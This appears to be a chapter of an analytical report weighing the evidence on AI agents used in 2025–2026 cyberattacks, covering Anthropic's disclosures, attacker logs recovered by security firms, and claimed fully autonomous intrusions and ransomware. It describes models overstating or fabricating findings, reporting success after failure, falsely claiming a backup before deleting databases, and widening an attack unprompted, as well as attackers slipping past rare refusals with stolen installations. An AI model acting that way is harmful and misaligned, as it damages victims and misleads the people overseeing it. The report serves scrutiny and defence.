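### Findings that were false

During the campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham added that it sometimes reported success after failing. The operators had to check the results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

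This is difficult to reconcile with operators who needed only two to ten minutes per exploitation sequence. That is enough time to read and approve a summary, but hardly enough to verify up to four hours of unreliable work. The operators may have checked less than they should have. They may also have checked the work outside Claude, where Anthropic could not see it, in which case humans did more of the work than Anthropic estimated.

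Toby Murray, a security researcher at the University of Melbourne, thought the false findings might explain why the attackers succeeded so rarely. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), he pointed out that getting AI tools to work reliably was still a major challenge even for ordinary users. His explanation is plausible, but large technology companies and government agencies are also hard targets for human attackers, and Anthropic did not break down the failures by cause.

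False findings also create a problem for investigators, because a model's log can record a successful break-in that never happened. Anthropic must have needed other evidence to confirm the handful of intrusions it reported, but it did not explain what that evidence was. Its team also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the investigation. That is a reasonable way to get through so much material, but it is another reason to want confirmation from the victims.

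### The cases of September 2026

The next large set of cases covered activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of them show how differently attackers divide work between agents and people.

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation, mainly targeted Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, but also went after companies that make military drones and their parts. AI agents researched targets, set up and ran phishing campaigns, carried out parts of the intrusions and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also monitored whether security products detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it when it was detected. A person made each targeting decision and refined the agents' workflows when needed, but scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

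Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations as targets in this group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the product's design from it. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a North African government authority.

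In GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations, people mostly built the systems and read their output. At least two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group's agents scouted foreign government networks, searched security products for unknown flaws and attempted intrusions. Thirteen more agents collected publicly available military and policy documents on a schedule. The operators took over when the automated work, or a weak password, gave them a way into a network. The agents searched worldwide, but the operators worked hands-on only against victims in China.

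Anthropic described three successes in some detail. The group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. The group's research into new flaws is harder to assess. It confirmed several flaws in one major security product in its own laboratory. The dozen or more that another workflow found in a month remain "possible" zero-days. Claude often overstated its findings for GTG-1002, so some may not be real.

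The label GTG-50014 covers several criminals whom Anthropic suspects of being ShinyHunters affiliates. The criminals gave AI agents broad goals, such as retrieving data with a stolen credential, and made the ransom demands themselves afterwards. The agents studied the victim's systems, then wrote and ran scripts until they had finished. After breaching one software supplier, the attackers extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens for the accounts of over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this work.

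In another breach of a software supplier, Claude acted more as an assistant, helping the attacker understand the supplier's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk. This breach exposed data from thousands of customer organisations, many more than the highly automated breach did. The number of victims depended mainly on how many customers the supplier had.

Anthropic reports as fact that the affiliates also stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. It reports only as the attackers' claim that they could control the current in electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. The attackers were demanding a ransom, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

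In the fourth case, GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen access to AI models. The hacktivist targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Sub-agents carried out reconnaissance, reviewed code and vetted findings from different AI models. The hacktivist directed the campaign and loaded tens of millions of rows into the search platform for stolen data. Anonymous websites then let anyone search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

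The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked in this case. The stolen material included donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. The hacktivist's success rate, at least one in three, was much higher than that of GTG-1002, which succeeded against only a handful of 30 targets. Claude models had improved between the two campaigns, but political parties and think tanks are presumably also easier to break into than major technology companies, so the difference in rates is weak evidence of how much the agents had improved.

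Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is a better guide to ordinary misuse than these selected cases. News coverage can also make those cases look more successful than they were. CyberScoop began its article on GTG-1002 by reporting that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a handful of intrusions. In *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, CyberScoop wrote that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count included organisations the group had only scanned or planned to attack.

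### The missing indicators

Security researchers immediately objected to the lack of indicators of compromise in Anthropic's report on GTG-1002. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report gave defenders nothing to act on, and that the techniques it described were all off-the-shelf and detectable with existing tools. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Murray explained that a victim Anthropic had missed could not learn from the report that it had been attacked.

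Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but objected that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done. They also did not know how often people had stepped in or how reliable the results were. Indicators of compromise would not have helped with these questions, because an address in a victim's records can confirm that an attacker was there, but not whether a person or a model chose the next command. To determine that, outsiders would need the prompts, the outputs and the failed attempts.

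Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham told Congress the same, adding that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This probably helped those partners look for the group, but it did not help hospitals or small manufacturers without such agreements, and it gave independent researchers nothing to check.

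More information about GTG-1002 has appeared since, but most of it comes from Anthropic. Graham's testimony added how long detection took and the grounds for attributing the campaign to China. MITRE ATT&CK now lists the techniques used at each stage of the campaign, based on Anthropic's report. Its entry describes the group as "likely China nexus", a slightly more cautious attribution than Anthropic's.

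The breach of the Mexican government agencies is more useful because researchers recovered the attacker's records. Check Point Research considers the operation's architecture similar to GTG-1002's. The case makes it much harder to argue that Claude Code could not have done what Anthropic described. But a different attacker ran the Mexican operation, so it can't confirm how many organisations GTG-1002 broke into or what share of the work GTG-1002's agents did.

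Anthropic has also become more open about indicators. Its September 2026 report lists them for GTG-20006, GTG-50014 and GTG-50029, but not for GTG-10007, so defenders can check three of the four cases against their own records. They still can't do this for GTG-1002.

Anthropic's account of GTG-20006 has the best outside support. Anthropic reported that the group had compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, in order to reach travellers connected with Ukraine. Microsoft (2026) had published its own investigation of the hotel attacks several weeks earlier, on 31 July. Microsoft had watched the attacks since early May and found compromised networks in several countries. The networks shared equipment and management systems, which suggested to Microsoft that the attackers had reached services used by many venues. This fits Anthropic's account of compromised suppliers.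 Microsoft also attributed the attacks to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic considers its own evidence consistent with that attribution.

Microsoft's findings are good evidence that the attacks took place and that Russian intelligence was behind them, but weaker evidence of AI's role. Microsoft wrote that the group used AI to support "a significant portion" of the operations, but did not say how large that portion was or how it was measured. Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its view of AI's role may partly come from Anthropic.

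### What a developer can see, and what it has to gain

Anthropic's records leave out the work attackers do themselves, such as writing software by hand, checking results on their own computers or discussing targets with colleagues, which makes AI's share of the work look larger than it was. The records also leave out work done by other companies' models, which makes AI's share look smaller. The hacktivist's agents vetted findings from several models, so Anthropic's records of that campaign probably omit some of what AI did. Only the attackers' own records could show which gap is larger.

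Anthropic also has a stake in how people understand these cases. After the GTG-1002 report, a US senator publicly called for AI regulation, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the senator he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack. LeCun was accusing Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would favour it, though he was not a neutral critic, since he worked for a competitor. But Anthropic did use the case to argue for policies when Graham cited it at the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing in support of government testing of AI models and continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. A story about a model that does the work of ten hackers also advertises the model, and Anthropic ended its report by recommending AI for cyber defence.

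The reports also include embarrassing disclosures: Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop a state-sponsored group for up to two weeks, and its model made up results. A company that only wanted to impress customers would have left out the fabrication, and Anthropic's critics know about it because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, deserves more caution. Strong safeguards on those models would explain the finding, as Anthropic suggests, but so would a failure to detect attackers.

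A developer's report may be the only evidence of some attacks. Check Point Research observed that every AI-run operation it documented in the spring of 2026 came to light through an attacker's mistake or a model provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' own defences. A careful attacker who uses Claude or another commercial model may therefore stay out of the public record unless the developer publishes a report. If the same attacker runs an open-weight model on private servers, no developer is monitoring its use.

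## Campaigns reconstructed from attackers' files

Claude Code, Codex and similar coding agents store logs of their users' prompts on the computers where they run, and attackers sometimes lose control of those computers. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of such logs from attackers. Other attackers leave scripts, plans and lists of victims on servers that anyone can open. In 2026, investigators used files like these to reconstruct four campaigns in detail. The targets were firewalls around the world, Mexican government bodies, at least 14 companies that one low-skilled attacker broke into, and online shops in four countries. The files help answer questions that Anthropic's reports left open, such as how often a person stepped in and what failed.

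### What the files can show

A session log records, in order, the person's instructions, the commands the agent ran, the output and often the model's written reasoning. The order helps in judging autonomy. If an agent starts probing a server that the operator has never mentioned, the log shows that the agent picked it, whereas readers of a summary written afterwards have to take this on trust. Anyone who has the files from the Mexican case can also count the prompts, whereas Anthropic estimated the agents' share of GTG-1002 from the pace and volume of requests.

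Attackers keep these files for their own use, so they have no reason to overstate the model's abilities or hide its mistakes, and a note that an attempt failed saves them from repeating it. Like AI developers, the security firms that recover these files have interests of their own, since they sell protection against such attacks, but they can let someone else check their work. The security firm Gambit brought in a second company, Dragos, for part of the Mexican case, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* gives its own analysis. In the Reuters story *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, Satter (2026) identified victims of the attacks on online shops by independently going through the attacker's records.

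Snorre Fagerland, the NorForge researcher who found the open Cairn control panels, redacted much of his evidence to protect the victims, so the public has still seen only extracts.

Source code shows what someone built, but not always who or what wrote it. The Amazon Web Services report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* inferred from the style of the firewall attacker's tools that AI had written them. For example, comments restated function names, and more effort had gone into formatting than reliability. Human beginners also write code like that, so a log of a model producing it would be stronger evidence. But logs leave out whatever the attacker did on another computer, and a model's logged claim that it broke into a system can be false, as in GTG-1002.

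One log directory can also contain the work of two people. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the malware-analysis group OALABS, describes an attacker who copied a complete Claude Code installation from a web developer's server, including months of the developer's sessions. OALABS separated the two people's work by putting the sessions in chronological order. Without that step, the researchers might have attributed the developer's website design to the attacker.

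The greatest weakness of this evidence is that it comes from attackers who failed to protect it. AWS called the firewall attacker's security "inadequate", and the attacker in the OALABS case ran his agents on a server whose owner noticed him. Snorre saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open Cairn panels, but assumed that state-sponsored attackers know how to secure a dashboard. A few weeks later, Unit 42 discovered another Cairn campaign, which it linked to Chinese intelligence collection with moderate confidence. Zorz shows that campaign's control panel behind a login page, which supports Snorre's assumption.

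Carelessness probably also affects how important the AI looks. Someone who stores victims' passwords on an open server may be inexperienced in other ways and depend more on a model, so recovered files may make AI-driven hacking look more like beginners' work than it is. Attackers' choice of software also affects who appears in the sample. Snorre describes Cairn as apparently one of the platforms users most often leave open, so its users are easier to find than those of platforms that require a password by default.

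### The firewall attacks

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, so its settings reveal much about that network and often include passwords. The firewalls' owners had left the administrators' login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check such as a code sent to a phone. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls.

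Amazon's researchers came across the attacker's server during routine monitoring. It held attack plans, source code and victims' settings, all unencrypted. The researchers concluded that the attacker was one person or a very small group, probably after money, with low to medium technical skill. The attacker used at least two companies' AI models. One wrote most of the tools and planned the attacks, with estimates of how long each step would take and how likely it was to succeed. Another helped when the attacker got stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker gave this second model a victim's complete network layout, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach further systems.

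At several organisations, the attacker took over the central directory of user accounts and copied every credential in it. The attacker also targeted backup servers. AWS considered this possible preparation for ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

The attacker mostly failed against anything harder than a weak password, and recorded the failures in their own notes. Some victims had patched the flaw, others had closed the necessary connection, and some exploits didn't apply to the victim's version of the software. The final assessment of one confirmed victim described its main systems as "well-protected". The models' commands were technically accurate, but when a network differed from the plan, the attacker couldn't repair a failed exploit or think of another approach. They moved on to an easier target instead.

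The 600 devices were therefore mostly easy targets. The figure is also a count of devices, not organisations, and AWS found groups of firewalls that seemed to belong to a single large organisation or to a company that manages networks for others. The break-ins themselves did not require a language model. Scripts have tried common passwords on login pages for decades, and one could easily manage 600 successes in 39 days, or about 15 a day.

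AI contributed more to the work around the break-ins, helping to write programs to sort the stolen settings, survey victims' networks and collect the results. AWS thought the number and variety of these tools would normally indicate a well-resourced development team. But AWS was judging how much work the tools represented, and some of them failed in slightly unusual conditions, so a smaller team might have managed with fewer, better ones.

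Amazon mostly describes assistance in the sense used earlier. The model planned and wrote code, and a person tried to follow the plan. Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI on one of the attacker's servers, which suggests that the attacker also had agents available, but the failures in the notes came from a person who couldn't interpret an error. An agent could have read the error and tried something else, but retrying an exploit wouldn't have worked where the victim had patched the flaw.

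### The Mexican government breaches

Gambit recovered the files from the Mexican case in late February 2026 and published its detailed findings in April. An attacker whom nobody has publicly identified had broken into nine government bodies since December and stolen large amounts of official data and civilian records. The files contained the 1,088 prompts and 5,317 executed commands, or about 4.9 commands per prompt.

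The average session in the Mexican campaign had 32 prompts and 156 commands, or about five commands per prompt. That is close to the ratio in a small programming job, since the agent that repaired the failing software tests took five actions after one instruction. The attacker could leave several steps at a time to the agent but kept giving it new instructions. This is strong evidence that the attacker did not type every command, and it makes it unlikely that the agents ran the whole campaign unattended.

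The average number of commands per prompt is a poor measure of the agent's longest stretches of independent work. If 1,000 prompts had each led to one command and the other 88 to 49 each, the total would be almost the same, but the agent would have run four fifths of its commands in long unsupervised stretches. Prompts also differ in importance, since one may set the goal for a week and another may only be an instruction to continue.

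Commands vary just as much in how much work they do. Claude wrote the attacker a 17,000-line program with 49 modules that could survey networks, collect passwords and search databases. Starting such a program takes one command, and so does listing the files in a folder. The ratio of 4.9 is therefore a better measure of how often the person intervened than of how much the software did.

The industrial security company Dragos analysed more than 350 files from the attack on the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Most were malicious scripts that AI had written. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and deploy the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write it up in Spanish.

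The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather intelligence across it. Claude found a server connecting the office systems to the industrial ones, through which staff can monitor and control equipment. The attacker had shown no previous interest in industrial systems and no real knowledge of them. Claude identified the server's purpose, rated it as an important target and looked for ways in. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled likely passwords and tried them in bulk. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial systems.

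The attacker had told Claude to explore the network, but Claude recognised the industrial connection unprompted. A human intruder with the same order would probably also have reported the most valuable thing they found. Still, Claude extended the attack to a kind of system the attacker had not been looking for, whereas in GTG-1002 people chose the targets. An attacker's ignorance of water systems, or lack of interest in them, therefore protects those systems less when an agent does the exploring.

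Dragos found no new capability against industrial systems in the files. In its view, the danger is that AI helps intruders who are already in the office network notice such systems and work faster. Claude identified the server within hours and turned a basic program for controlling compromised computers into a dependable one in two days. Dragos says writing such tools traditionally takes days or weeks. That estimate is based on experience, but nobody timed a person on the same job, and Dragos sells the kind of industrial monitoring it recommends in response.

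### More than 1,000 sessions by one attacker

The OALABS case, published in June 2026, began when a server owner who knew the researchers found an intruder using the machine to attack others. Before cleaning it, the owner copied the intruder's working directory, which contained more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions, as well as tools and records documenting break-ins at 14 or more companies. The attacker had used Claude Code for nearly all of the hacking and Codex only a little.

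The attacker often gave the agent only a vague request to investigate a target. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, Claude then researched the target's internet-facing services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote exploits, checked that the access worked and collected data. The researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical skill he appeared to lack.

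Vague requests don't prove that an attacker lacks skill. An expert with a capable agent might also write brief requests, and the attacker in the later Cairn campaign gave very short instructions too. The earlier attacker's failures to hide his identity are better evidence of inexperience. He asked Claude to edit a CV containing his full name and education, and later revealed his home IP address to it while checking whether someone had hacked one of his own machines. Neither mistake directly measures his ability to break into a network, but together with his vague requests they make the researchers' conclusion plausible.

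Claude wrote a report on each breached target, explaining how it had got in and what the data might be worth. In one session it ranked the breached companies by the ransom they might pay, in a document titled "Goldmine". The attacker also obtained a list of ways to profit from the stolen data, including extortion and selling access to other criminals. Help Net Security reports that nothing in the logs confirmed that he had made any money. He may have received payments that the logs don't record.

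Dividing the 14 breaches by 1,000 sessions doesn't give a success rate, because one company can take up many sessions and some sessions, such as the one about the CV, had nothing to do with hacking. The breaches do show that the access was real often enough to matter. The tools and breach records that OALABS recovered alongside the logs are an important check on the agent's own reports.

The agents rarely refused. OALABS counted nine policy blocks by Claude and one by Codex, or fewer than one per 100 sessions. Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to profit from the data, which a hired tester would have no reason to ask. Some requests about money still went through.

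The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least one generation old when OALABS published. Newer models might have refused more often. OALABS argues against simply adding more refusals, partly because attackers could switch to less restrictive models and partly because Claude repeatedly blocked the researchers while they were building a tool to analyse these logs. They have experienced the problem themselves, but they also belong to the group that stricter models would inconvenience most.

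The stolen installation may also have made the attacker harder for Anthropic to recognise, if its account still belonged to the web developer. The attacker had stored several other stolen Claude Code installations, so he apparently made a habit of taking them. Such thefts make it harder for AI developers to identify an attacker from the account holder's identity.

### The Cairn campaign

In September 2026, Gambit reported on criminals who had attacked online marketplaces. On a server it had recovered from them, it found several agent frameworks, including Cairn, which users operate through a web page. Snorre then searched the internet for other Cairn panels open to anyone. He considered more than 20 of them probably malicious, and 14 of those seemed to belong to the same Chinese-speaking operation. They contained more than 1,100 projects, Cairn's term for tasks with a starting point and a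 goal.

From 25 September, this operation's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mainly online shops in the US, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October they had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies, according to Satter. They used Anthropic's Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker had described the preferred methods in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours.

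The agents could change direction when they got stuck, whereas the firewall attacker had given up in similar situations. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for related systems and found a control panel open to the internet. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run their own commands on the server behind it. Snorre, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Satter that this was beyond the level of an amateur using other people's tools.

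People, or scripts they had written, did some of the work before the agents started. Snorre quotes a typical task in which the agents received a list of real shops with substantial traffic. Software had already confirmed that each shop accepted orders. Software may also have selected the shops, but someone had decided to look for busy ones and built the system that found them. Snorre attributes the 14 panels to one cluster of activity because information on the panels links them. This is a slightly weaker claim than the Reuters account of a single hacker, since several people can share a set of panels.

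The count of more than 100 companies comes mainly from what the agents recorded in Cairn, but other evidence supports part of it. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), a summary of the investigation, says the researchers directly verified several compromises and found the attackers' access tools on some sites. The home-appliance maker SharkNinja confirmed a breach. The farm-equipment maker Deere said it had taken action after the incident and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The engine manufacturer Cummins was still investigating, and two smaller businesses acknowledged being compromised. The other victims did not reply to Reuters.

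A breach of a company's website can also be much less serious than a breach of the company itself. SharkNinja's site contained only product support information and was separate from the company's other systems, and an outside supplier ran the Cummins site. Satter could not establish how much data the attacker had taken from any of the victims. The researchers found hundreds of passwords, keys and other secrets across the malicious panels, but an automated check classified only 11 percent as valid, according to Radar Digital. Some of the rest may have worked once and since expired.

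### What the $5,000 rests on

Snorre's estimate that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens attracted attention because it implied that a break-in costs about $50. Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. The estimate doesn't come from a bill. Radar Digital reports that NorForge had no access to the agents' actual token use, and that it estimated an average of about $5 per project, including projects that failed or stopped early. It also estimated that about 10 percent of projects succeeded. The cost of a success follows from those two numbers:

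$$\text{cost per break-in} = \frac{\text{cost per project}}{\text{success rate}} = \frac{\$5}{0.10} = \$50$$

A hundred break-ins at $50 each cost $5,000. At $5 each, the 1,100 projects would cost a similar amount, $5,500, but this does not confirm the estimate because it uses the same $5 guess. The success rate is also uncertain because different groups set different conditions for counting a project as complete. If a project cost $20 and only one in 20 succeeded, each break-in would cost $400 and the 1,100 projects would cost $22,000.

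The duration of the attacks provides a rough check on the $5 average. A project that lasts 23 hours and costs $5 uses about 22 cents' worth of tokens an hour. That is very little for an agent working continuously, but possible if the model is cheap or the agent spends much of its time waiting for scans. The average includes many projects that stopped early, so the successful ones probably cost more than $5 each.

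The estimate also covers only tokens, not the servers, the system for selecting shops or any time the attacker spent setting up and reviewing the results. But the attacker may have paid less than the tokens were worth. The attacker in the OALABS case used stolen Claude Code installations, and the French-speaking hacktivist worked entirely on stolen access. The $5,000 is therefore best understood as a guess at the value of the computing. Even if the guess is ten times too low, $500 per break-in would be far less than companies normally pay for a professional penetration test.

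The campaign that Unit 42 investigated suggests that the 10 percent success rate isn't inherent to Cairn. Its operators ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and gained access or data at ten of them. Zorz reports that the operators often typed little more than a web address and a one-line goal, as in the larger campaign. But they seem to have tried a stronger model on targets where a weaker one had failed, and at least one task included network details and shared passwords gathered beforehand. The two rates use different definitions of success, and 19 organisations is a small sample, so the comparison cannot show how much the preparation helped.

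Satter reports that in August Gambit also found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, to break into seven organisations. In September Gambit documented breaches at 25 companies, apparently in the same marketplace campaign that led Snorre to the open panels. Attackers stole at least 600,000 credit card records in that campaign. It had at most a quarter as many victims as the one Snorre found, but there is much clearer evidence of what they lost.

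### Skill, defences and the work left to people

| Campaign | Attacker's apparent skill | What the targets' defences were like | What people still did | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Low to medium | Weak passwords on open login pages; better protection further inside some networks | Followed the AI's plans and ran many of the tools | More than 600 devices |
| Mexico | Unknown, with no real knowledge of industrial systems | Open to well-known techniques; the utility's industrial login held | Gave a new instruction about every five commands | Nine government bodies |
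| OALABS case | Low | Exposed services with exploitable weaknesses | Named targets and asked how to profit | At least 14 companies |
| Cairn | Unknown | Varied; about nine in ten projects did not succeed | Set the goal, methods and criteria for choosing shops | More than 100 companies |

The attackers in the firewall and OALABS cases appear to have had similar skills. The firewall attacker got sound plans from a model but failed when carrying them out required understanding. The attacker in the OALABS case left that work to an agent, which could write an exploit, test it and revise it when it failed. This suggests that a low-skilled attacker gains more from handing over the whole cycle of trying and correcting than from getting better advice. Two cases can't prove this, since the targets differed and only Amazon describes the failures in much detail, but the explanation fits how coding agents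 work.

The recorded failures have more in common than the successes. Patched software stopped the firewall attacker, and a login that resisted guessing stopped Claude at the water utility. Both are ordinary protections that worked whether or not the defender recognised that AI was involved. But an agent's persistence makes partial protection less useful. The firewall attacker left when the obvious routes were closed, so a company only had to be harder to break into than other targets. The Cairn agents could spend a day on one target and search for a forgotten system connected to it, at almost no cost to their operator.

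Only the Cairn figures include both attempts and successes, so the cases can't show whether attackers became more successful as they handed over more work. The attacks on the nine Mexican organisations may also have done more harm than those on 100 shop websites. Over the year, the human role shifted from running tools and steering sessions towards setting criteria for a large number of attacks. But each case involved a different attacker, and others whose servers haven't been found may still be steering agents by hand.

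People also had to turn access into money. The attacker in the OALABS case asked an agent for ideas on how to do this and has no confirmed income. The Cairn operation seemed to be collecting lasting access to payment systems for later use. The operator of the mass-scanning system in The DFIR Report concentrated on selected victims. An agent that can break into 100 companies in three weeks gives its owner 100 sets of stolen access to examine, and the owner may never exploit most of them.

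## Attacks reported to have run without a person in the loop

A person is "in the loop" if an attack can't continue until that person chooses or approves the next step. In 2026, Google and the cloud security company Sysdig each reported attacks that they said ran without a person in the loop, and each called its case a first. An attacker can be out of the loop and still have picked the victim, paid for the servers and written the agents' instructions. Wherever investigators know who did those jobs, a person did them, sometimes with a chatbot's help.

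### exploit_agent

The November edition of Google's quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system that the company's threat analysts found on an exposed server and named exploit_agent. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, the system continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security update. An update reveals weaknesses in the old version, which some website owners are slow to replace. The system works out what the update repaired, drafts an exploit for the old version and runs it.

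The flaws it uses have already been fixed by the software's maker, so they are not zero-days. Google's analysts think using AI this way may be more efficient for attackers than searching for unknown flaws, because an update limits how much code the model has to examine. John Hultquist, their chief analyst, told Newsweek that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

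Google's analysts found the software together with data stolen from victims and scripts for searching networks, guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites. One script removed rival attackers' backdoors. The analysts concluded that attackers had, for the first time, automated both finding and exploiting flaws with no person involved. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a person could have run the scripts by hand to steal some of the data. Logs linking a particular theft to an unattended run would be the best evidence for it.

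Google's conclusion also covers only two stages of an attack, finding a flaw and exploiting it. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) describes an operation with no human involved at any stage. The scripts for later stages were on the server, but that doesn't show that agents ran them unattended.

The stolen data suggested that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Matthews (2026) points out in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. A system can launch many exploits without breaking into anything. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thought AI had probably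 written them. exploit_agent may have a similar failure rate and still be worth running, since each attempt costs its operator little.

Google calls the attackers Russian-speaking because of Russian comments in the code, and names no group or government. The comments don't identify the attackers, since people speak Russian in many countries and programmers copy each other's code. One comment is an instruction to enter the access keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat". It reads like a chatbot's advice to someone it is writing software for. If so, AI helped build the system and its user was chatting in Russian. The instruction also means that a person had to supply the keys before anything could run.

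### Credential theft in under six hours

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to attack others. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the attacker obtained thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

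SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the attacker built the system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. The agents then scanned for targets, collected credentials and dealt with technical problems without an operator. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) counts planning, building and running the campaign in the six hours, which appear to start only after the first break-in. The agents also followed playbooks prepared in advance, so the preparation may have taken much longer than the attack, as it may have for GTG-1002.

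Many of the credentials may also have been invalid, like most of those on the malicious Cairn panels, and Google has not reported what the attacker did with them.

Google did not put the campaign in its top category, although headlines called these agents autonomous. In the same September edition, Google said its analysts had not yet seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. The attacker had planned and built the campaign that same day, so a person was at least close at hand, even if the agents did their own troubleshooting.

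### Sysdig's two cases

Sysdig captured its first agent-run intrusion on 10 May 2026. The attacker entered a server through a known flaw, found cloud credentials, used them to obtain a key to another server, and copied an internal database. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) attributes the part after the break-in to an AI agent because the commands seemed to have been composed during the attack. The attacker guessed at the contents of a database that nothing on the server identified, used details from one command's output in the next command, and included a note in Chinese about seeing what else was possible. Clark accepts that the attack's speed proves nothing, since a good script is also fast.

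All of this comes from the last 113 seconds of the attack. Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the times he lists span 69 minutes, from 18:23 to 19:32. Sysdig saw no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the attacker leaving the first server and first using the stolen cloud credentials. Clark thinks the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another. If a person did that by hand, the attack had a person in the loop, and the agent worked alone for about two minutes of it.

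The second case is much stronger. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig considered the first documented ransomware attack that a language model had run from start to finish. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator. The agent got into a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and from there attacked a company's production database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and entire databases, and left a ransom note. Sysdig counted more than 600 distinct pieces of code in the attack.

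At one point the agent created an administrator account for itself and could not log in. It worked out why, deleted the account and created a working one. The correction came 31 seconds after the failed login, too little time for a person to read the error, find the cause and write 15 lines of code. This is better evidence of autonomy than GTG-1002's request rate, because an ordinary scanner can't diagnose an error its author never expected. The agent made similar corrections throughout the attack.

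They show that software was making the technical decisions, but Clark acknowledges that Sysdig could not see the operator's instructions to the agent. He later told CyberScoop that a person had set up the operation, provided the servers and chosen the victim, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. The agent already had the database administrator's password when it connected, and the source of that password is unknown. A login that Claude could not guess had stopped it at the Mexican water utility, so the operator may have spared this agent the hardest part of the job by supplying the password.

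The attack made little sense as extortion. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The agent also claimed to have backed up the databases before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. The payment address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which a model could have reproduced from its training data. But the address is also a live wallet with 737 transactions, and Sysdig could not tell whether the operator controlled it.

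Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton, a colleague at the security company Expel, who believed that a distinctly unskilled person was directing the model. The missing key fits that view, but it also supports Sysdig's. It suggests that nobody competent was supervising the attack, because anyone who had checked the code with extortion in mind would probably have noticed that there was no way to sell the data back.

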